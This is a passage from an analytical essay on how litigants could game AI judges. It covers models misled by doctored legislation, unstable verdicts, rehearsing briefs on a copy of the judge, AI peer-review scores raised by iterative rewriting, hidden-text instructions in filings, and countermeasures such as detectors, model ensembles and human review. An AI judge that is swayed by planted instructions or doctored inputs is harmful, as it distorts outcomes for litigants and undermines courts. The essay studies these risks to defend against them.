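| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far below that with the doctored documents, even on a set where they could answer most questions from memory. A few false passages caused much of the drop. Altering a fifth of the text cut the score of a smaller version of GPT-OSS from 88.4% to 35.7%.

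Molfetta and colleagues think that bigger models are more inclined to rationalise the claims in any text that looks authoritative. A simpler explanation is that following the false clues took several steps of reasoning, and the bigger models were better at this. A human lawyer with no other copy of the legislation might have been misled too. The weakness also appeared in medicine, where four of the seven models did even worse when the researchers doctored the background material for the questions.

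The models could not look up the real legislation, though a court's system might be able to. An opponent can also expose a false citation because, unlike a hidden instruction, it is visible. But false law does reach courts. According to Suttle, one database had counted 1,598 cases of filings with AI-invented sources by July 2026. Most were presumably accidents. The experiment suggests that someone trying to mislead a court would do better to misstate the date or scope of a real law than to invent a case, since a quick search would show that the law exists.

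### Different answers to the same question

An AI judge can also reach different results when given the same wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 split decisions from US federal appeals courts, including the ones from which Suttle and Lillis later drew their American cases. They put each one to three models 20 times, with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 changed its choice of winner between runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

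These figures count a question as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differed. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers just gave different weight to the arguments. A human judge might also weigh the arguments differently on another day, but courts treat openly random decisions as a serious matter. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a child custody matter by coin toss.

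All three models are now old, but the newer models in the Suttle and Lillis experiment were also inconsistent. When shown no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95% to 97% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 89% to 93% of the time.

If an AI judge is inconsistent, a party can improve her chances by submitting the same case more than once. If a model finds for her in 30% of runs, three independent attempts give her about a 66% chance of at least one win. Courts don't normally allow three attempts at the same case, although litigants sometimes manage to choose which human judge hears them.

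Inconsistency in an AI judge makes it harder to rehearse a brief on a copy of that judge. If one draft wins 70% of the time and another 80%, a single run of each gives almost no evidence about which is better, and detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 300 runs of each. A firm with automated access to the model could do this easily, but it would be tedious for a person typing into a chat window.

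### The advantage of better-resourced parties

Suttle warns that a judge who is too easily persuaded gives a structural advantage to people who can pay for the best advocates. Human courts already have this problem. AI judges would make it worse if they are easier to persuade than the judges they replace, but nobody has compared how easily the two are persuaded.

The experiment also gives some reason for hope. Its strongest and weakest advocates were both general-purpose commercial models from the same company, so a litigant without a lawyer could narrow the gap considerably by using a better chatbot, which costs far less than hiring a better barrister. She would still have to give it the right facts, whereas every advocate in the experiment started from the same tidy summary.

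Many litigants would struggle to present their cases well. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an estimate that about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, chief judges and court clerks said that filings by people without lawyers are often hard to read, leave out important information, or bury the key facts in a long story. In another study, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock online court portal. Retired judges, who weren't told who wrote each claim, rated the lay claims lower on the whole, though there were exceptions in both directions.

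Lou and Shin also tested whether messy writing makes models less accurate. They gave 100 multiple-choice law questions to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, then asked the same questions with typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery added. Accuracy generally fell. This is weak evidence about AI judges, because the models were small and old, and they were answering exam questions instead of weighing two sides. The typing errors were also extreme, since even the mildest version had a typo in every fourth word.

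The omissions are probably a bigger problem than the typos. A judge model can ignore bad spelling, but it can't weigh a receipt that the tenant never mentioned. A human judge at a hearing can ask her whether she kept one. An AI judge that decides on documents alone would have to ask too, or the party with a lawyer will win some cases only because the lawyer knew what to include.

Litigants with money can also pay for procedural tactics. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), simulated litigants learned to run up their opponents' costs and delay proceedings without breaking the rules. However, the judge in that simulation was a set of probabilities, not an LLM.

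## Which weaknesses AI judges share with the earlier systems

An AI judge shares some weaknesses with every system described so far, but it shares the most with a human judge. The table compares both with six earlier systems on nine features that make an assessment easier to game. A "yes" means the weakness is present. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

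| System | Loose proxies | Party controls input | Unverified input | One rule for everyone | Known criteria | Cheap rehearsal | Sharp threshold | Paid helpers | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay-scoring software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Credit scores | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search rankings | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
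| Risk tools with interviews | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | None documented | Partly |
| Prison drug programme (RDAP) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colombian poverty index | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI judge | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Human judge | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |

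The two judges differ in only two columns. An AI judge applies one rule to everyone, and litigants can easily test many versions of a filing on it, or on a copy of it, before choosing one.

### What the judge reads

AI judges partly share the earlier systems' reliance on loose proxies. E-rater rewarded long words and PageRank counted links, and people could supply both without writing better essays or running better websites. A medical record of addiction was also a loose proxy, because an inmate could tell his doctor what to write. Missed payments, past convictions and dirt floors were better proxies because they correlate with default, reoffending and poverty.

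An AI judge reads the argument itself rather than checking a fixed list of features. Posner and Saran found that where the law was clear, a model could follow it more accurately than human judges did. But in close cases, the result also depended on the order of the briefs and who had written them. Human judges also use loose proxies, such as a defendant's remorse where the law makes it irrelevant.

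AI judges fully share the earlier systems' weakness of letting the assessed party control the input. A litigant writes her own brief and picks her own exhibits, as a candidate writes her own essay. A borrower has much less control over her credit file, and in Colombia officials entered most of the false answers.

AI judges partly share the earlier systems' weakness to unverified input. Essay-scoring engines don't check facts, and Google didn't check why someone had made a link. Lenders' records were accurate, but nobody checked whether an authorized user knew the card holder. Courts can demand original documents and punish lies. But an AI judge that works only from documents can't question a witness, so it relies more on the other side to point out what is false.

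### Rules, criteria and helpers

Where many courts use the same model, AI judges fully share the weakness of applying one rule to everyone. Human judges differ from one another, as did the prison staff who decided which inmates met the drug programme's criteria.

AI judges partly share the earlier systems' weakness of having known criteria. Colombian officials had the whole formula, ETS published e-rater's features, and Google gave only general advice. Litigants always know a good deal about what should count, because the law is public and courts give reasons, but they don't know the model's own leanings, such as whether it favours the side that makes more arguments.

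A litigant who can test drafts on an AI judge beforehand can see which one wins without understanding the model. Cofone and Strandburg argue that complexity helps protect a scoring model, but it does little to stop this kind of trial and error, even though an LLM is far more complex than any scoring formula.

AI judges partly share the earlier systems' weakness of sharp thresholds. Colombia's health insurance had a cut-off score, lenders have cut-offs between bands, and the prison programme either admitted an inmate or refused him. Courts have thresholds too, including filing deadlines and the standard of proof. Badhe expects software agents to search deadlines and other procedural gates for loopholes, which would work whether the judge is a human or an AI. On the merits, however, a judge announces a winner and not a score, so a party can't see how close she was to the threshold. If she can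 rehearse before an AI judge, she can run her brief 100 times and count the wins to estimate this.

AI judges fully share the earlier systems' exposure to paid helpers. Firms sold essay templates, links and coached answers, and rented out payment histories. There are exceptions, since Colombian mayors seem to have helped in exchange for votes rather than money, and nobody has documented a business that coaches defendants to beat a risk tool. Every court system already has lawyers, whom people pay to improve their chances. Unlike link sellers dealing with Google, lawyers owe duties to the court and can lose their licence for deceiving it.

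### Rehearsal before a human judge and an AI judge

Lawyers practise for oral argument on a substitute, because the judge who will decide the case isn't available. According to *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), Dale Ho, a civil-rights lawyer who later became a judge, prepared by speaking to a mirror and turning over index cards with questions on them. Litigants with more money hire former judges to hold a mock hearing. The paper tests whether AI can make this cheaper by imitating the questions that individual justices ask.

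A litigant may have access to the same AI judge that will decide the case. The AI Arbitrator is the clearest example, because its owner also sells access to the same reasoning in a simulator. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page says customers can use the product for "testing strategies" before or during a binding arbitration. One party uploads the claims and evidence for both sides, corrects the AI's list of issues, and receives a simulated decision that explains the result issue by issue. The simulator therefore shows a customer the kind of analysis that the parties cannot see in a real case.

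The simulation doesn't perfectly match the real process, because the customer has to guess what her opponent will file and the simulator leaves out the human arbitrator, who may change the real draft. The Association presents it as a way to assess a dispute and perhaps settle it, which is a legitimate use. The page doesn't mention a limit on repeated runs.

Gandall and colleagues, who made Arbitrus.ai, imagine letting a party ask the machine in advance how it would rule. They concede that someone could then query it for hours looking for a loophole in a contract, and that companies would do this more than consumers, who are busy with other things. Arbitrus.ai didn't offer this function at launch.

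If a court uses an ordinary commercial model, anyone can buy access to the same model. They would still lack the court's instructions to it, which can matter a lot.

### An illustration: filing the best of 20 drafts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lawyer can write many drafts of the same brief, and their chances of winning before a particular AI judge follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. About two thirds of the drafts then have a chance between 42% and 58%. She writes 20 and files the best one. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so her chance becomes

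50 + 1.87 × 8 ≈ 65%

Further drafts add less and less. The best of 100 would average about 70%.

This assumes she can tell which draft is best, but she sees only a win or a loss from each run. If she runs every draft once and files one of the winners, her chance rises to just 51%. It reaches about 59% with 25 runs of each draft, or 500 in all, and about 63% with 100 runs of each.

The gain also depends on how closely the rehearsal model matches the judge. If a draft's chances on the two have a correlation of 0.5, she keeps half the gain and ends up at about 57%, and if they are unrelated, she gains nothing.

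*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much of the possible improvement can be lost to an imperfect match. A judge model picked the best of four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference ratings of answers to the same prompt, and its picks achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. At that rate, the lawyer's 15 points would shrink to about three. One reason was that the model gave many answers the same score. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the model to compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%. A lawyer with a poorly matched model should therefore ask it which of two drafts is better instead of asking it to score each one.

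Nobody has measured how much one lawyer's drafts differ, and 8 points may be too high. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, even a change of advocate often had only a modest effect on the large commercial judges.

### Experiments with AI peer reviewers

The closest real tests of rehearsal come from scientific publishing, where conferences have begun to try out AI reviewers. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that revised papers to get better reviews from such a reviewer. For up to eight rounds, it read three AI reviews and rewrote parts of the paper such as the abstract, the discussion and the account of earlier research. Each round, it then collected new reviews and kept the revision only if the new reviews were more favourable. It could not change the data, figures or equations.

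Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale across three reviewer models, and 75% of papers gained at least a point. Much of the gain came from repeated rewriting. On a subset of papers, a single rewrite after one set of reviews raised one reviewer's scores by 0.33 points, while the full system raised them by 1.53. Keeping the best-scoring version also favors lucky scores, but a reviewer's scores for the same paper usually varied by less than 0.3 points, so luck can't explain most of the rise.

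The most effective changes altered how the reviewer understood the work. One reviewer first complained that a paper had used only two datasets. The revised paper called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then listed them as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6. Scores for papers with real gaps in their experiments stopped rising at about 5 to 5.5, which suggests that presentation can only partly make up for such gaps.

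Yang and colleagues also submitted the revised papers to models other than the one used for rehearsal. The average gain was 1.42 points when the models matched and 0.88 when they didn't, so about 60% of the gain carried over. All six mismatched pairs showed a gain, ranging from 0.13 to 1.93 points. A litigant who doesn't know which model the court uses can therefore expect to gain something from rehearsal, but the gain may be small.

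"Presentation-only" is too generous a description of these edits. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and by their ratings only 20 pairs kept the same scientific content. The conclusions and main claims had changed most. Some of the revised papers apparently claimed more than the originals, which a reviewer ought to notice.

A second study, *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It put 984 papers through ten rounds of review and cosmetic editing, after which 36% scored higher and 22% lower. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, so most of the changes were due to chance. Allowing the editing model to invent evidence didn't work any better. The study's program built on every edit, even when the score hadn't improved, whereas the system of Yang and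 colleagues discarded failed edits, as a litigant would. This may explain much of the difference.

Peer review also differs from a lawsuit in that nobody argues against the paper. In a lawsuit, if both sides rehearse equally well, their gains should roughly cancel out. Rehearsal would distort verdicts when one side could do more of it, just as a ranking is distorted when some people can game it more easily than others. The party that hadn't heard of rehearsal or couldn't pay for thousands of runs would often lose.

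### The opposing party

AI judges don't share the earlier systems' lack of an opponent when both sides in a dispute have competent lawyers. This is the biggest difference between a court and those systems, where rivals rarely had a chance to object. Suttle and Lillis say a fair hearing includes the right to a decision based only on material that the parties could see and answer. They add that, in its classical origins, the duty to hear both sides was also about accuracy, because a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to be right.

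An opponent is a better check on some tactics than on others. She can produce the receipt that disproves a false claim, look up a misdescribed statute, or point out that the evidence is still only two datasets. She can find hidden text if she thinks to look for it. But a well-chosen heading or an effective order of arguments contains no false claim for her to rebut, so she can only respond by tuning her own brief.

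The protection disappears when she doesn't turn up. Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, describes how American debt-collection suits end in default judgments, often because low-income defendants can't afford a defence even when they have a good one. He cites average lawyers' fees of $292 an hour and a cost of $2,754 to $6,370 for common disputes. Someone wrongly sued for $2,000 could easily spend more on a lawyer than she would save by winning. If she doesn't contest the claim, the judge hears only one side, and several models were easiest to sway in that situation. Still, an AI judge that read every default claim closely might catch more errors than a busy clerk.

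AI may bring some of these defendants back. *The New Pro Se* (2026) points out that people without lawyers can quickly adopt cheap public AI tools, while courts adapt more slowly. Arbel expects the same fall in costs to produce more claims of every kind, including abusive ones, but doesn't confidently predict the net effect.

Some benefit hearings are designed without an opposing side. In American disability-benefit hearings, for example, the Social Security Administration normally sends no lawyer to argue against the claimant, so the judge has to test the claim herself. An AI judge in that position would be exposed to the same kind of coaching as the prison drug programme was. It could check past earnings against the agency's records, but it could not use them to check how much a claimant's back hurts.

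Deciding a case on documents alone is also risky when one side has no lawyer. The AI Arbitrator began with construction companies, which can usually afford lawyers. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* also notes that the human arbitrator may reject the AI's analysis. A tenant facing her landlord's lawyer under the same procedure might leave out a key document or miss hidden text in the landlord's filing.

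### How litigants game human judges

Litigants can sometimes choose their human judge, though they can't rehearse on one. Until 2022, anyone who filed a patent suit in Waco, Texas, knew that it would go to Alan Albright, the only federal district judge there. Albright openly welcomed patent cases, and by 2021 nearly a quarter of all new American patent suits were filed in his court. In July 2022 the district's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered that new Waco patent cases be randomly assigned among 12 judges. Filings there fell, and the Eastern District of Texas soon became the country's busiest patent court.

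The plaintiffs clearly believed that the judge mattered, and they acted on that belief in very large numbers without breaking any rule. The concentration of cases does not show how many would have ended differently elsewhere, since plaintiffs may have wanted a fast trial or an experienced judge as much as a sympathetic one.

Companies also sell information about judges. Pre/Dicta's *Strategic Foresight in Litigation* (2025) advertises predictions of judges' behaviour to corporations with many lawsuits, arguing that judges' tendencies affect results. The document is a sales pitch and gives no accuracy figures.

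A 2019 French justice reform law forbids reusing judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they decide, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The ban makes it harder for litigants to exploit a judge's habits and for researchers to expose a biased judge. It would do little to protect an AI judge. A profile of a human judge depends on cases she has already decided, but anyone with access to an AI judge can test it on a thousand invented ones.

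Another weakness of private arbitration, Gandall and colleagues point out, is that human arbitrators know a company may go elsewhere if it keeps losing before them. They offer no evidence that this affects arbitrators' decisions, and they are selling AI arbitration as the alternative. Using an AI arbitrator may not remove this pressure, because the company that owns it might also worry about losing fees.

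### Whether a single AI judge would end judge-shopping

Supporters of AI judges can argue, with some truth, that if every court used the same one, plaintiffs would gain nothing by choosing to file in Waco. Critics can reply, also with some truth, that any trick that worked once would then work everywhere.

AI judges would prevent judge shopping only if every court used the same model. If courts adopt different models, plaintiffs will look for the one that suits them, as patent owners looked for Judge Alan Albright. In arbitration, the company that drafts the contract often names the provider, so it may be able to choose the model before there is any dispute. Even a single model changes when its maker updates it, and a plaintiff who prefers the old version can hurry to file before the update.

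The danger in the second claim is scale. Any advantage patent owners gained by filing in Waco was limited to that court, whereas a flaw in a shared model affects every court that uses it at the same time. But "everywhere" is too strong, because models are harder to sway where the law is clear, and an opponent can expose a false claim or copy a useful technique. A court that discovers the trick can also fix the flaw for every case at once, while hundreds of human judges would each have to learn about it.

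Using several models would reduce the danger less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten LLMs as judges of other systems' output and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

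independent judges. For ten judges that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of grading model, and more capable versions didn't remove the problem.

Neither study used legal cases. Human judges surely also share some errors, since they learn the same law and read the same precedents, but nobody has a comparable figure for them. If the 0.21 figure applied to courts, an appeal panel of three different models would be equivalent to about two independent judges. Three copies of the same model would be equivalent to even fewer, because whatever misled the first would probably mislead the other two.

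## Which countermeasures a court could adopt

Unlike Google, a court has to give reasons that the losing party can appeal against, hear her before it acts against her, and treat like cases alike. Each countermeasure from the earlier cases puts some judicial duty under strain:

| Countermeasure | Where someone tried it | What happened | Duty under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Colombia's second poverty index | Some manipulation continued | Reasons and appeal |
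| Frequent changes | Google, Pearson | Worked until people adapted | Like treatment of like cases |
| Automatic flagging | ETS, Pearson | Few false alarms, but Pearson's detector missed many templates | Right to be heard |
| Penalties | Google, the 2026 court sanctions | J.C. Penney fell in the rankings; the effect on other people is unknown | Fair warning and proportion |
| Verified inputs | The prison drug programme | Coaches allegedly had clients create medical records | Access for people without documents |
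| Less weight on easily altered features | FICO, the Kenyan experiment | Smaller errors in Kenya; outsiders can't check FICO's filter | Right to argue a case |
| Several models or randomness | Patent cases in Waco | Filings there fell after random assignment | Equal justice |
| Human review | GRE essays, Edgenuity | Readers catch nonsense, but only if they read it | The judge's duty to decide for herself |

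### Secrecy and the Loomis case

The best-known American ruling on secret scoring in court is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report with his scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision, as *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017) records.

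Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court disagreed, largely because he could check the information used to calculate it. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, including the number of his earlier arrests (12), and he could have contested any answer. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

But checking the inputs doesn't expose a mistake in the formula, and the secrecy caused trouble in this case. Loomis also objected to the tool's use of gender. He said it treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of gender without settling who was right.

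It also barred judges from using a risk score to determine how severe a sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies question its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.

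Loomis is weak support for keeping an AI judge's workings secret. The court allowed an undisclosed formula because a human judge had other grounds for the sentence and explained them. If an AI drafts the whole decision, its output is much closer to being the deciding factor.

An LLM can at least write reasons, which COMPAS can't. Those reasons may not reveal what determined the model's output, but a losing party can still test them. If the draft ruling says that a tenant produced no receipt, she can point to the receipt in the file.

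### How much to disclose

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the authorities may need to hide part of how they choose tax returns to audit or passengers to search, because tax cheats and terrorists would otherwise learn to avoid selection. Disclosure can also expose private data.

Instead of full publication, *Accountable Algorithms* proposes designing systems so that outsiders can verify what matters. An earlier summary with the same title (2016) suggests thinking in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that stay true whatever the input. A court might promise, for instance, that every claim filed in March went to the same model with the same instructions. To back this up, it could publish in advance a digital fingerprint of the model and instructions, a short code computed from the files that changes if anybody alters them. An auditor sworn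 to secrecy could later confirm that the court had used those files, without the public seeing them.

Cofone and Strandburg ask the assessor to justify anything it keeps secret. They would generally disclose what a model predicts, since the people assessed can't change that, and show each person the data held about them. If publishing everything would invite gaming, they would list the features and withhold the weights. An assessor with a weak proxy should look for a better one instead of hiding the weak one.

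Both positions allow an assessor to publish some things and withhold others, so they are closer than they sound. For a court, Cofone and Strandburg have the better starting point, since a party can't answer reasons she never sees. But their reassurance about gaming applies poorly to LLMs, because a litigant who can test drafts beforehand can game the model without knowing how it works. Writing in 2019, they also set aside models that process raw, unlabelled data because assessors rarely used them to decide about individuals, but an LLM reading a brief is such a model.

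A court should therefore guard access to a working copy of its AI judge most closely. If it uses a model that anyone can rent and also publishes its instructions, every litigant can practise on it. If only the court can run the model, it can publish the instructions and error rates at much less risk. Outside researchers would then need supervised access, or nobody could test the model for bias. A rich litigant could still practise on a similar model, but in the peer-review experiment only about 60% of the gain carried over.

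A court can keep the settings of its hidden-text detector secret with a clear conscience, because they have no bearing on who should win.

### Updates and random assignment

Suppose a court replaces its model on 1 April. Two tenants with identical leases and broken boilers sue their landlords, one in March and the other in April. If only one wins, the court has no legal reason to give for the difference. Human courts also change how they decide cases, but a higher court normally makes the change in a published decision that explains why.

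Freezing the model isn't a good answer either, because any trick that works would keep working, and the Wisconsin court insisted that risk tools need regular adjustment as populations change. A reasonable compromise is to update the model on announced dates, run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past cases, and publish how many results differ. When a court blocks a trick already in circulation, it should apply the fix to every pending case.

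A court would also have to keep each old version of its AI judge in case of an appeal. This is difficult with a rented model because its maker can withdraw it, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro.

Adding randomness to the verdict itself is out of the question, as the Virginia judge who tossed a coin found out. Picking at random which model hears a case is easier to defend, because courts already assign human judges that way. But it would do little against rehearsal. Take the lawyer in the earlier invented example, whose best draft raised her chance of winning by 15 percentage points. If the court picks among three models, she has practised on one, and 60% of her gain carries over to the other two, her average gain is

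1/3 × 15 + 2/3 × 9 = 11 points

She could also practise on all three models. If the court ran every case on all three and sent disagreements to a human judge, the outcome would at least not depend on which model a case happened to be assigned, although models that share errors will sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

### Flags and penalties

Hidden text is the easiest trick to stop. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes how the company's legal assistant software, CoCounsel, handles it by reading an image of each page instead of the text stored in the file. This is a seller's description of its own product, but the method makes sense.

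If the software silently drops a hidden passage, nobody learns that a party tried to cheat. The court could instead compare the stored text with the visible text and flag any difference. Scott Schlegel, a judge, likewise wants tools to show anything suspicious to a human, according to Thomson Reuters' summary of his comments on the Connecticut case.

A detector's flag doesn't prove guilt. Suppose 10 of 10,000 filings contain a hidden instruction, and the detector catches nine of them but also flags 0.5% of the other filings, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 flagged filings, about 15%, would contain a hidden instruction. The rest might contain leftover template text or scanning errors. ETS could send a flagged essay to another marker and do little harm, whereas a false accusation of fraud can damage a lawyer even if the court withdraws it. The court can keep the flagged passage from the AI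 immediately, but it should tell both sides and ask for an explanation before it punishes anybody.

The penalty needed to deter hidden instructions depends on how often the court catches them. The fine in Parauapebas was 10% of the claim. If a hidden instruction raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, it is worth about 5% of the claim, so a 10% fine outweighs it only if the court catches more than half of all attempts. At the Brazilian maximum of 20%, catching more than a quarter is enough. Nobody knows what share of attempts courts actually catch. Lawyers also risk suspension, which probably frightens them more than the fine. A litigant with no money may ignore a fine, so an order to file on paper works better because it prevents the manipulation.

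A court could forbid lawyers from rehearsing with a model, but penalties would be of no use because the court could hardly find out what a lawyer had typed in her own office.

### Evidence that is hard to shape

Courts can readily follow Cofone and Strandburg's advice to use verified records because they can order a bank or an employer to produce them. But strictly requiring documents would hurt people who are paid in cash or rent a room without a written lease. A court can give a bank statement more weight than a party's own account and still hear the party.

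The same approach is a rough substitute for the Kenyan adjustment, which needed weeks of experiments. Judges already know that an email from the week of the dispute is harder to shape than a statement written for the lawsuit, and a court could instruct its model to give the email more weight.

To reduce the effect of style, a court could have one model turn both sides' filings into a plain list of facts, evidence and legal points. The parties would correct the list, and a second model would decide the case from it. This would remove clever headings and polished prose, but it might leave in loaded descriptions, such as the "complementary data regimes" that an AI reviewer responded to favorably. It could also lose a good argument that doesn't fit the list, so the parties would need the right to add missing arguments.

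### Whether human review catches gaming

Most official rules on AI in court rely on a human to make the final decision. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or if it is used in a similar way in arbitration and mediation. Recital 61 adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

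The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts decisions in small claims as high-risk, with no exemption. It does the same for a system that recommends whether a claim is admissible on more than technical grounds, even if court staff review the recommendation. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, having a human in the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, but the rules for that class require one. The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, with no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

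The main obligations for these systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the change, which took effect on 27 July 2026, was part of the first formal set of amendments to the Act. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives courts a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make gaming harder.

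American guidance is looser. The think tank R Street describes four levels of risk drawn up by the National Center for State Courts. Drafting opinions is only a moderate risk, for which a human should actively verify accuracy. Sentencing recommendations are high-risk and need a human decision, and courts shouldn't automate decisions about prison or family relations at all. So far, 17% of state courts use generative AI, and 70% forbid staff to use AI tools for court business. Brazil's courts have binding rules, which *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares to the European Act. The rules ban some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others.

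Reviewers may not catch enough errors. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants spotted invented quotations and allegations nobody had made. R Street blames automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Invented quotations are also fairly easy to check, whereas a draft that leans towards the better-rehearsed brief may contain nothing false for a reviewer to find. Two incidents can't show how often review fails, but they show the value of letting the parties read the draft, which the AI Arbitrator doesn't allow.

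A court could test whether reviewers catch gaming by giving them practice files with planted flaws and counting how many they find. It could learn more from this than from counting how often reviewers overrule the machine. Wisconsin's corrections department, for example, predicts that its staff will disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases. Even if that prediction is right, staff who picked those cases without noticing any gaming would correct only about a tenth of the gamed scores.

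A court could also ask judges to write down their own view before they open the AI's draft, so that the draft can't influence it. The judge in Loomis said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. He may be right, but he had already seen them, so nobody can check. The European Commission gives courts another reason to work in this order, because a tool that only checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions she has missed can qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules. But the judge then does most of the work herself, so the court saves much less time.

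### A small-claims procedure

Suppose a tenant sues for the return of a $900 deposit, and the landlord says she ruined the carpet. A court could combine several of these measures as follows:

1. **Both sides answer the same questions on an online form.** The form asks whether they have photographs, receipts or messages, so the tenant is less likely to leave out something useful. It doesn't stop either of them from lying.
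2. **The software reads only what is visible and flags any hidden text.** This stops white-text instructions. It has no effect on persuasive writing that everyone can see.
3. **The court checks payments against bank records.** The landlord can't deny receiving the deposit, but no record shows whether the stain was there when she moved in.
4. **The AI lists the facts and arguments, and both parties correct the list.** Each can now catch the other's false claims. If one of them never responds, the case goes to a human judge, because several models were easy to sway when they heard only one side.
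5. **The model decides the case four times, twice with each side's argument first.** Unless all four results agree, a judge decides without seeing them. A case that the model would decide the same way in 95% of runs produces four matching results about 81% of the time, and one it would decide the same way in 70% of runs does so only about 25% of the time. Most close cases, where advocacy matters most, therefore reach a judge. A brief so well tuned that it wins every run does not.
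6. **The parties read the draft, and a judge considers their objections.** The model shouldn't do this itself, since it may give way too easily to an argument against its own earlier ruling, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The judge may still approve a bad draft out of habit, so the loser can ask for a fresh hearing before a different judge. A tenant who has lost heart probably won't ask.
7. **In one case in ten, chosen at random, a judge decides first and never sees the AI's result.** These cases give the court something to compare the AI with.

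None of the first six steps stops a company with hundreds of flats from rehearsing its standard arguments on a similar model, but the last step might reveal it. If the company wins 80% of the cases that go through the AI but only 60% of those judges decide alone, a hundred cases of each kind would be enough to show that the gap is very unlikely to be chance. If rehearsal gains the company only three percentage points, the court would need several thousand of each to detect it.
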